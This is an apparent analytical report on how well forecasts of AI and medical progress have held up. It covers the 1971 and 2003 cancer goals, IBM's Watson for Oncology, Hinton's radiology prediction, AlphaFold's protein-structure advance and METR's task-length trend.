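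Forecast dates for broad AI achievements still move later as well as earlier. Metaculus runs a question on when the first "weakly general" AI, a system that passes a fixed set of varied tests, will arrive. The median forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though scores on individual benchmarks were rising very fast. In July 2026 it stood at August 2028, with about 1,800 people forecasting. Nobody knows yet whether that date is wrong.

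### Why surprises are a poor guide to the base rate

People remember the sceptics who were wrong, and timing adds a less obvious bias. Suppose experts set a date ten years away for each of 100 milestones and are perfectly calibrated, so that 50 arrive before the date and 50 after. A reviewer who lists the milestones reached in the first five years will find that all of them came early, because the late ones take more than ten years to arrive. The reviewer could easily conclude that experts are always too pessimistic, even though these experts were unbiased.

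Armstrong and Sotala's data have the opposite problem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so a prediction could only have failed by being too early. A prediction of human-level AI in 2100 could not yet have failed. The fifteen failures therefore show that some people were too optimistic, but not that optimism was more common than pessimism.

Public predictions also skew early because people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so and to have others record it, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Someone who thinks AI is a century away may never mention it, and so isn't counted as having made a prediction. After comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimates this bias at less than ten years. It suspects a larger bias, on the scale of decades, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it (AI Impacts' *Selection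 bias from optimistic experts*).

In the 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists about when human-level AI would arrive. Most apparently expected it to take until after 2014, and they were right. Yet Armstrong and Sotala's collection seems to count the whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single enthusiast's.

Twelve of fourteen recent forecasts of AI test results were too low, though two of the twelve were almost exactly right. The fourteen include four from Steinhardt's first year, four from the 2022 tournament, five from the 2025 survey and one for LiveCodeBench Pro. Steinhardt's own two forecasts for 2023 missed slightly, one too high and one too low.

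Twelve out of fourteen is a lopsided result, but it somewhat overstates the evidence because the same benchmarks appear more than once and a single cause, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of the misses. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast covered all of 2026, so it is on the list only because it has already failed, whereas a correct forecast could not be scored yet. Similarly, only an AI winning gold could have settled the Olympiad question early. Without those two, the count is ten out of twelve, so the tendency to underestimate benchmark scores is probably real.

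A fair summary of the base rate is that, since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. This tendency doesn't extend to technology as a whole. Mullins found no such tendency in long-range forecasts, and participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology.

### What the early milestones have in common

The milestones that came early were almost all digital. An AI system can attempt a mathematics problem without anyone building a machine, buying materials or asking permission. Most were also quick to score, because a computer can check an answer against a key or run a program to see whether it works. Practice material was plentiful too. Minerva's developers trained it on about 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text.

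A computer had already won at Go when Grace and colleagues ran their survey, but it had practiced far more than a human player does. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. They then asked when a program would beat the best players after playing only as many games as a human does. The median answer was about 2034.

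These three properties don't guarantee fast progress. The test of resistance to deliberate deception was digital and easy to score, yet forecasters still overestimated progress on it. Reading medical scans also seems to have these properties, but AI has not replaced radiologists. Some things outside benchmarks do keep pace, as AI companies' revenue shows, but customers can start paying for a digital service within minutes, and no regulator has to see years of results first.

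Benchmarks also tend to be tidier than the work they represent. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's research problems have clear feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system can therefore match a human expert on the test well before it can do the expert's job.

Some steps in medical research, such as predicting a protein's structure, share the properties of the early milestones. Researchers already had many known structures to learn from and could compare a prediction with a laboratory measurement. Bringing a new cancer treatment to patients has none of these properties. Someone has to manufacture the treatment, doctors have to follow patients for months or years to learn whether it works, and each patient supplies only one result. AlphaGo played more than 90 million practice games without harming anyone, while a Phase 3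 trial with 3,000 patients supplies 3,000 results.

Better simulation could make the record of early milestones much more relevant to cancer. If a computer model of the human body could reliably predict how a trial would turn out, AI could practise treatments on millions of simulated patients, much as it practised Go. This is a serious possibility, but no one has yet shown that a model can stand in for a Phase 3 trial, so a forecast that depends on one is speculative.

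Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, meaning progress that comes from hard work and money, from insight, meaning progress that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take but poor at predicting insight. Running a trial is mostly grind, so a forecaster can say with some confidence that a drug entering Phase 1 today is years from approval. Working out what drives a poorly understood cancer takes insight. AI may well bring that insight sooner, but a forecaster can't tell from a benchmark score when it will come.

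## Medical breakthroughs promised by a date that passed

In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the people who launched the American campaign against cancer in 1971 expected grind to solve a problem that needed insight. Their hope came with a date, so we can compare the evidence they had with what happened. We can make much the same comparison for IBM's Watson for Oncology and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. All three are famous because they failed, so they can't supply a base rate. They are more useful for finding whether a forecast went wrong in the measured capability, the continuation of the trend, or the link to the outcome.

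### A cure for cancer by 1976

In the 1969 newspaper advertisement *Mr. Nixon*, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer urged President Richard Nixon to fund a cure for cancer by 1976, a date it chose because it was the 200th birthday of the United States. It argued that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 others. It also quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who believed the country was close to a cure and lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon.

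In September 1970, Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, as McKenzie recounts in *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (1971), a briefing paper for legislators. A panel of 26 consultants then proposed an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA, with a budget rising to $1 billion in 1976.

Much of the hope came from drugs for leukaemia and from research on viruses. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, pointed out that more than 110 viruses could cause cancer in animals. But McKenzie notes that nobody had yet isolated a cancer-causing virus from a human being. *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, an undated memo from supporters of the campaign, concedes that drugs could successfully treat only "minor forms" of cancer. Drugs brought only temporary remission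 from the cancers that killed most people.

The cures were real, but they were only first demonstrations, like the early programs that impressed Herbert Simon. A forecast based on patient survival rates would have been much less hopeful. According to McKenzie, one cancer patient in five survived in 1930 and one in three in 1971, a gain of about a third of a percentage point a year. At that rate, about 35% would have survived in 1976. The age-adjusted cancer death rate had risen from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 129 in 1967, mainly because of lung cancer.

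The campaigners were therefore assuming that money would lead to cures, and the memo supported this by comparing cancer to the atomic programme, the moon landing, tuberculosis and polio. However, the engineers who planned the moon landing already understood the physics they needed, and doctors knew which germ caused tuberculosis and which virus caused polio. Nobody had comparable knowledge of most cancers.

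Nixon was more careful than the campaigners. In his statement, he gave no date for a cure and warned that biomedical research was "notoriously unpredictable". He signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. In an August 1975 broadcast that Retro Report replays, an NBC reporter said there was "little tangible to show for the money". 1976 passed without a cure.

### The goal of ending cancer deaths by 2015

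In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In an interview that the institute published under the title *2015* (Miller, 2003), he said medicine would do this without curing every cancer, by eliminating many and controlling the others so that patients lived with them as people live with diabetes.

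In The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), von Eschenbach called the goal "a natural extrapolation of the progress that has been made." He said that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. As an indicator, he cited the number of published cancer research papers, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

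Those two figures imply a doubling time of about nine years. At that pace there would be 2.5 times as many papers by 2015, which is nothing like the growth in the penny's last days. A running total of papers is also a poor measure of progress, because it would have kept rising even if scientists had published less each year and learned nothing that helped patients.

The Cancer Letter's editors pressed him on the link between knowledge and survival, pointing out that Iressa, the newest cancer drug, was helping about one lung cancer patient in a hundred. They also asked where the drugs to prevent cancer would come from. He replied that researchers had already proved such prevention could work and he just needed more of these drugs. Like earlier campaigners, he was extrapolating from the first demonstrations that an approach could work.

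Some of his evidence came from clinical trials. At the end of 2002, 100 new cancer drugs were in Phase 3, though he acknowledged that the FDA approved only a handful of drugs a year. The optimism spread to the Senate, where Arlen Specter asked in 2005 what it would take to reach the goal five years early, as von Eschenbach (2005) recounts in *Director's Update*.

Someone could accept that papers, funding and laboratory technology were growing and still doubt the forecast. The forecast depended on more knowledge of cancer bringing a proportionate fall in deaths, which did not happen.

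### The US cancer death rate since 1991

The best single measure of progress is the age-adjusted death rate, which shows how many people would die of cancer if the population's mix of ages stayed the same. The US rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society. The average fall was about 1.3% a year. *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel, 2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and estimates that it has averted 4.8 million deaths.

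This decline is a great achievement, but it is slow. At 1.3% a year, the death rate falls by about 14% in twelve years, the time von Eschenbach allowed for ending cancer deaths. Halving it would take 53 years, and a 95% fall, which Amodei has suggested AI could bring about, would take about 230.

The number of cancer deaths has risen because the population has grown and aged. About 323,000 Americans died of cancer in 1969, and Siegel projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. Incidence is also rising for several major cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer.

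Some of the progress since 1991 came from knowledge doctors already had in 1971. McKenzie names cigarettes as the major cause of lung cancer and cites an estimate that 15% of all cancer deaths would disappear if Americans stopped smoking. He also cites the American Cancer Society's view that earlier and better use of existing methods would save one patient in two instead of one in three. Faster discovery does little to speed up this kind of progress, which depends on people giving up cigarettes and getting to a doctor in time.

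We can't use the series to predict what AI will do, since almost all of it predates capable AI. But a steep fall in cancer deaths would be a sharp break from the trend in those deaths, and anyone who predicts one needs evidence for the break. The promise for 2015 also relied on steep growth in some other quantity.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's computer system Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then applied it to medicine. The hope that it would transform cancer care had no single deadline, but one of its best-known projects had a clear start and end.

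That project began in 2012 at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Watson was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer so that doctors could give better advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital shelved the project in late 2016, as Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports, after spending more than $62.1 million.

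MD Anderson had never put the system into use. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, nobody had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient records, so it couldn't handle current patients' data, and there were also problems with contracts and procurement. The university had not given up on the idea. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that, according to a spokeswoman, the university was inviting proposals from new partners and IBM could apply again.

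IBM also sold Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended treatments for individual patients with any of 13 cancers. Studies presented at a major cancer conference in 2017 astounded researchers by showing that Watson could devise effective treatment plans, according to Cancer Health. But that June and July, presentations inside IBM included strong criticism of the product. Customers and IBM's own medical specialists had reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to documents obtained by the medical news site STAT and summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) says that no patients were harmed.

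The documents blamed the way IBM's engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained the software. They had trained it on a few hypothetical cases and the preferences of a few specialists. IBM had said publicly that the recommendations drew on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

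This promise failed mainly because it relied on a measure of the wrong capability. *Jeopardy!* had shown that Watson could answer quiz questions, which is poor evidence that it could choose cancer treatments. To test whether it could, researchers would have had to compare patients whose doctors used Watson with similar patients whose doctors didn't. At MD Anderson, the link between capability and medical results failed too, because even a system that gives excellent advice is useless if it can't read the hospital's records.

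In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics part of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Companies sell businesses for many reasons, so the sale is weaker evidence against Watson than its users' complaints are.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had better evidence than IBM did. In 2016 he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Fortune (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret scans better than humans by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest.

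Deep learning, which Hinton helped to develop, had recently become very good at recognising what was in an image. Gans, an economist who heard the talk, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was that AI would take over the diagnostic task and remove the need for a human, and Hinton was an expert on that question. Whether the advice was right also depended on many things outside his expertise.

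Radiologists did not disappear. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expects the profession to grow by 26% over the next 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025 and demand for them is growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Pay is better evidence about the whole profession than hiring at one large clinic, which may be unusual. If AI had made most radiologists unnecessary, their pay should have come under pressure.

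The technology did improve. AI is now typically very good at finding and measuring a specific abnormality, such as a growth in the lung, and radiologists use it. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

So the forecast went wrong mostly in the step from reading images to doing the job. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose, for illustration, that reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and AI makes it twice as fast. Each case then takes 75% as long as before. If the number of cases rises by a third, perhaps because scans have become quicker and cheaper, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Predicting employment therefore requires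 knowing how radiologists spend their time and how many scans doctors will order, as well as how accurate the AI is.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The revision is reasonable, but it drops the date, which made the original forecast useful to anyone deciding whether to train as a radiologist. A forecast of direction alone is also very hard to prove wrong. If medical schools had taken his advice, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists at a time when they want more.

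### Whether today's AI is different

An optimist could reply that Watson is poor evidence about today's AI. IBM's specialists had to prepare Watson for each type of cancer, whereas a general model learns from an enormous range of text and can answer questions nobody prepared it for. This is a good reply, because Watson's main problem was weak capability, and the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that general models are far more capable.

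The reply is less persuasive about radiology and the 2015 goal, where capability or knowledge grew but the link failed. More general AI might also strengthen the link. A model that could read medical records in any format might have avoided MD Anderson's problem with its new records system. A model that worked out what drives a poorly understood cancer would supply the insight that campaigners lacked in 1971. These hopes are plausible, and researchers can test them.

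One test would check for the faults that IBM's customers reported. Researchers could run a system on several hundred consecutive patients from hospitals that had no part in building it, and record its recommendations before anyone knew how the patients fared. Specialists would then look for dangerous advice without knowing whether each recommendation came from the AI or a doctor. Good exam results can't replace this test, because a real patient's record may be incomplete or wrong.

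Safe advice might still make no difference to patients, so the next test is a randomised trial in which only some patients' doctors use the system. Suppose 60% of patients normally survive for five years and the system raises this to 65%. Researchers would need to follow about 1,500 patients in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Hospitals would also have to keep using the system after the trial and its funding ended.

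The final test is the cancer death rate. If AI doubled the average yearly decline from 1.3% to 2.6%, the rate after five years would be about 6% lower than on the old trend, or nearly 40,000 fewer American deaths a year at present numbers. A change that large would be easy to see, but only after a delay, since the figures published in 2026 cover deaths only up to 2023. Statisticians would then have to separate the effect of AI from those of less smoking, earlier detection and treatments already on their way. A sudden improvement in brain tumours would be especially informative, because smoking and screening have little effect on deaths from them.

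## Protein structure prediction: a scientific problem that AI largely solved

Cancer research missed the dates that campaigners set in 1971 and 2003, but AI progress on protein structure prediction was faster than expected. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and progress had nearly stalled when DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) took it up in 2016. By the end of 2020, its system AlphaFold 2 had largely solved it. Judging whether AI could do the same for cancer requires knowing why it succeeded on this problem and how much the solution has helped patients so far.

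### From sequence to shape

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, can be read cheaply from DNA. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. Scientists have therefore determined the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand of the proteins with known sequences this way. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone is called the protein folding problem.

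Researchers could not find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, a full search would take 10^34 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) explains that even with a list of candidates, researchers had no rule accurate enough to tell the right shape from wrong ones that looked almost as plausible.

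Since 1994 researchers have measured progress in a blind test called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They send teams only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. No system can have been trained on the answers, which removes a common objection to benchmark scores.

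CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one so that the two match as closely as possible, and then look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four percentages:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

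If the percentages were 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score would be 82. A score of about 20 means the predicted structure is largely random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Above 50, the overall fold is usually right. CASP's assessors have long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimentally determined structure, since experiments have errors too.

### What a forecaster would have predicted in 2016

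The table shows approximate best scores from 2006 to 2020. The hardest targets are proteins that don't resemble any known structure.

| CASP round | Hardest targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 35 | 60 |
| 2008 to 2016 | rarely above 40 | 60 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 60 | over 66 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 92 |

The scores for all targets, and the 87, come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. The 35 comes from *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*, and the other scores for hard targets come from Hill and Stein. Neither of the last two sources specifies that its figures are for the hardest targets, but they almost certainly are, because the overall score had already reached about 60 by 2002.

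By 2016, scores for hard targets had risen about five points in ten years. At that rate, the score would have been 42 in 2020 and reached 90 around 2116. The overall score had been flat for 14 years, so extrapolating it would have given no date for reaching 90. The error bars would also have been misleadingly narrow, because Farmer and Lafond's method bases them on how much a series has fluctuated in the past, and this one had barely moved.

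A second CASP measure gave some warning. Teams also predicted which pairs of amino acids would end up close together in the folded protein. The best team's predictions were 26.7% correct in 2014 and 74.4% correct in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. For 2016, Buchan and Jones (2017) reported 43% for their own system in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*. A forecaster who understood how these pairs constrain a protein's shape could have expected better structures soon. But pair predictions barely improved after 2018, reaching 75.1% in 2020, while the structure score rose sharply, so they gave warning of only the first of AlphaFold's two jumps.

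Forecasting became easier after that first jump. In the 2018 blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that if the new pace held, the problem might be nearly solved in two more rounds, or four years, but it took only two years.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) reported in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that AlphaFold 2's structures were about as accurate as experimental ones for roughly two-thirds of the 2020 targets. In one case, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, probably because they are close to the maximum score. Scores were flat, then rose steeply, then levelled off, so extrapolating from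 either of the first two periods would have produced a wrong forecast.

### Why the problem yielded

AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of other people's experiments. Structural biologists have been depositing their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so before publishing a paper. They have now solved about 130,000 different protein structures. At $100,000 each, repeating that work would cost about $13 billion. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with its shape in a standard format, which makes the archive excellent training data. Teams also shared a measure of accuracy, the GDT score, and a laboratory could check any prediction against an experiment.

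The rest of the information came from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may stop the protein from working unless the other changes to fit. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and researchers can find such pairs by lining up related sequences. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* reports that David Baker's laboratory used this method in 2014 to predict a structure accurately without a similar known structure as a guide. The method needs a great many sequences, and a steep fall in the price of DNA sequencing had made hundreds of millions available.

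AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for proteins related to the target and aligns their sequences. A neural network called the Evoformer then processes this alignment together with a table of the spatial relationships between pairs of amino acids. It uses its distance estimates to interpret the mutations in the alignment, which in turn help it refine those estimates. A second network, the structure module, places the amino acids in three dimensions. The system then feeds the result back in and repeats the process three times, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes. It also estimates how accurately it has placed each amino acid. Hill and Stein note that AlphaFold 2 does nearly as well when it has no similar experimental structure to work from, so it isn't just copying known structures.

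Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that atomic accuracy did not seem to require detailed simulation of the physical forces between atoms, as CASP's organisers had long assumed it would. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the problem needed insight, but the insight was a better way of learning from existing data. DeepMind could therefore test each idea on a computer without waiting for new experiments.

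### What happened to research afterwards

In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, including almost every human one, and a year later it released more than 200 million. Before the first release, experiments had determined the structure of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). Three studies from 2025 and 2026 try to measure what scientists did with the new structures.

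Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, a result that Google DeepMind (2025) highlights, but there was no significant increase for individual researchers and laboratories. The study can't establish causes, because the best-funded and most productive scientists may have adopted the tool sooner. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it.

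Hill and Stein isolated the effect better by comparing how research changed between 2017 and 2024 for proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. About 8% of the roughly 550,000 well-documented proteins in their sample already had one, so a prediction added little for them compared with the rest. Papers on matters other than structure, such as a protein's function or its relation to disease, rose by 16% to 25% more for the previously unsolved proteins, and by at least 35% more in 2024. Papers on the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, so AlphaFold probably caused the shift.

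The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, was studying how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led her team to propose that three sperm proteins, including one with no known role in reproduction, form a complex that the egg protein recognises. The team's experiments confirmed this, which makes it a laboratory-confirmed finding in this report's terms, one stage beyond help with research.

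Structural biologists still have work despite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures stayed about the same after its release. Many crystallographers now use a predicted structure as the starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, especially when the protein is unlike any whose structure has already been solved.

Mohnen and Gans, by contrast, estimate that AlphaFold 2 raised the number of experimental structures by 41% for proteins that it predicts confidently along their full length. The two findings are compatible if laboratories moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, which would raise the count for the latter without changing the total. Nearly all of the rise came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and entirely new folds became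 rarer.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who found that AlphaFold users solved structures less similar to known ones. It is therefore unclear whether AlphaFold has widened or narrowed the search for new structures. This matters because later AI systems will train on the structures experimenters choose to solve now.

### What a structure adds to finding a drug

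Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein. Developers first establish which protein matters in a disease, then look for molecules that bind to it and improve the best ones. Next they study, mostly in animals, how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and whether it is toxic. Finally, they test the drug in people. A predicted structure helps most with the search for a molecule. Researchers can use it to simulate which of many molecules would fit the protein before making any of them, and to see where to alter a promising one so that it fits better.

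Hill and Stein illustrate the sequence with saquinavir, an early HIV drug. Experiments showed that the virus could not produce infectious copies of itself without a certain enzyme. This persuaded structural biologists to solve the enzyme's structure, which they first reported in 1989. Chemists then designed molecules to block the enzyme, and the FDA approved saquinavir six years later, in 1995, even though regulators were hurrying because of the AIDS epidemic. The structure was also useful because scientists already knew that the virus needed the enzyme. Koller points out that AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape but not whether the protein is the right target.

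A prediction can also miss details that a drug designer needs. AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a protein's usual shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or to another protein. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. Even an accurate structure does not show whether a drug will damage the liver or whether enough of it will reach a tumour.

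The time saved is also modest compared with the whole of drug development. Suppose a drug takes 13 years to develop, including one year to solve the structure of its target. An instant prediction would shorten the project by less than 8%. The gain could be larger if structures led developers to targets they would otherwise have ignored. Hill and Stein looked for signs of this in a public database of experiments that test whether molecules bind to proteins. They found no significant increase in such experiments on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the estimates are imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work secret.

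One possible explanation is that scientists had already solved the structures of all the good drug targets. Hill and Stein doubt this because drugs may be able to act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that biologists still know too little about what the other proteins do. If so, the recent growth in basic research on these proteins may lead to new drugs later.

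### AlphaFold as evidence that AI can end disease

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, treats the system as an early example of how AI could end disease. Scores for protein structure prediction had been almost flat for over a decade before they jumped, so a slow trend in biology doesn't rule out a sudden advance. That gives optimists a good reply to anyone who points out that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by only about 1.3% a year since 1991.

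The usual objection is that cancer research lacks the conditions that made the advance in protein structure prediction possible. As Transformer puts it, "There is no Cancer Data Bank." DeepMind also knew that the answer would be a three-dimensional shape, whereas a cancer treatment could be a small molecule, a vaccine or a living cell. Much of the data doesn't exist yet either. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug.

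Taken literally, the objection is too strong. Scientists have published DNA sequences from many thousands of tumours, and survival is a score that everyone accepts. But the Protein Data Bank pairs each protein's sequence with its correct shape, while a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received, not which other treatment would have worked better. For a cancer that nobody can yet cure, no archive contains the right answer. Checking a proposed treatment also takes years, whereas CASP's assessors can score a prediction as soon as they have the experimental structure.

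Some smaller problems in cancer research resemble protein folding more closely, such as predicting how tightly a molecule will bind to a given protein. AI could plausibly improve quickly at this, because the public database that Hill and Stein used contains over 24 million binding measurements, and a laboratory can check a new prediction without involving a patient. But the measurements cluster on a small number of well-studied proteins. The protein that many antidepressants target has more than 16,000, while most proteins have none. If a little-studied protein turned out to drive a cancer, researchers would first have to measure how tightly molecules bind to it.

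## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI has been much steadier than the scores for protein structure prediction. It comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Anyone who wants to predict when AI will do months of a scientist's work would probably start with this trend.

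### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR now calculates it from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

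An AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.6, the system should succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes.

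METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a system again after it fails therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

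### How fast the horizon doubles

The table shows some of the leading systems since 2023. Most of the figures come from METR (2026), which published them in January with a larger set of tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was reported by The Decoder.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
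|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

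In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the January figures for recent systems are somewhat too high. The correction is small compared with the growth in the horizon, which rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months.

METR gives three doubling times for the length of tasks AI can complete: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. They differ mainly because the trend lines start in different years. Later estimates are about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

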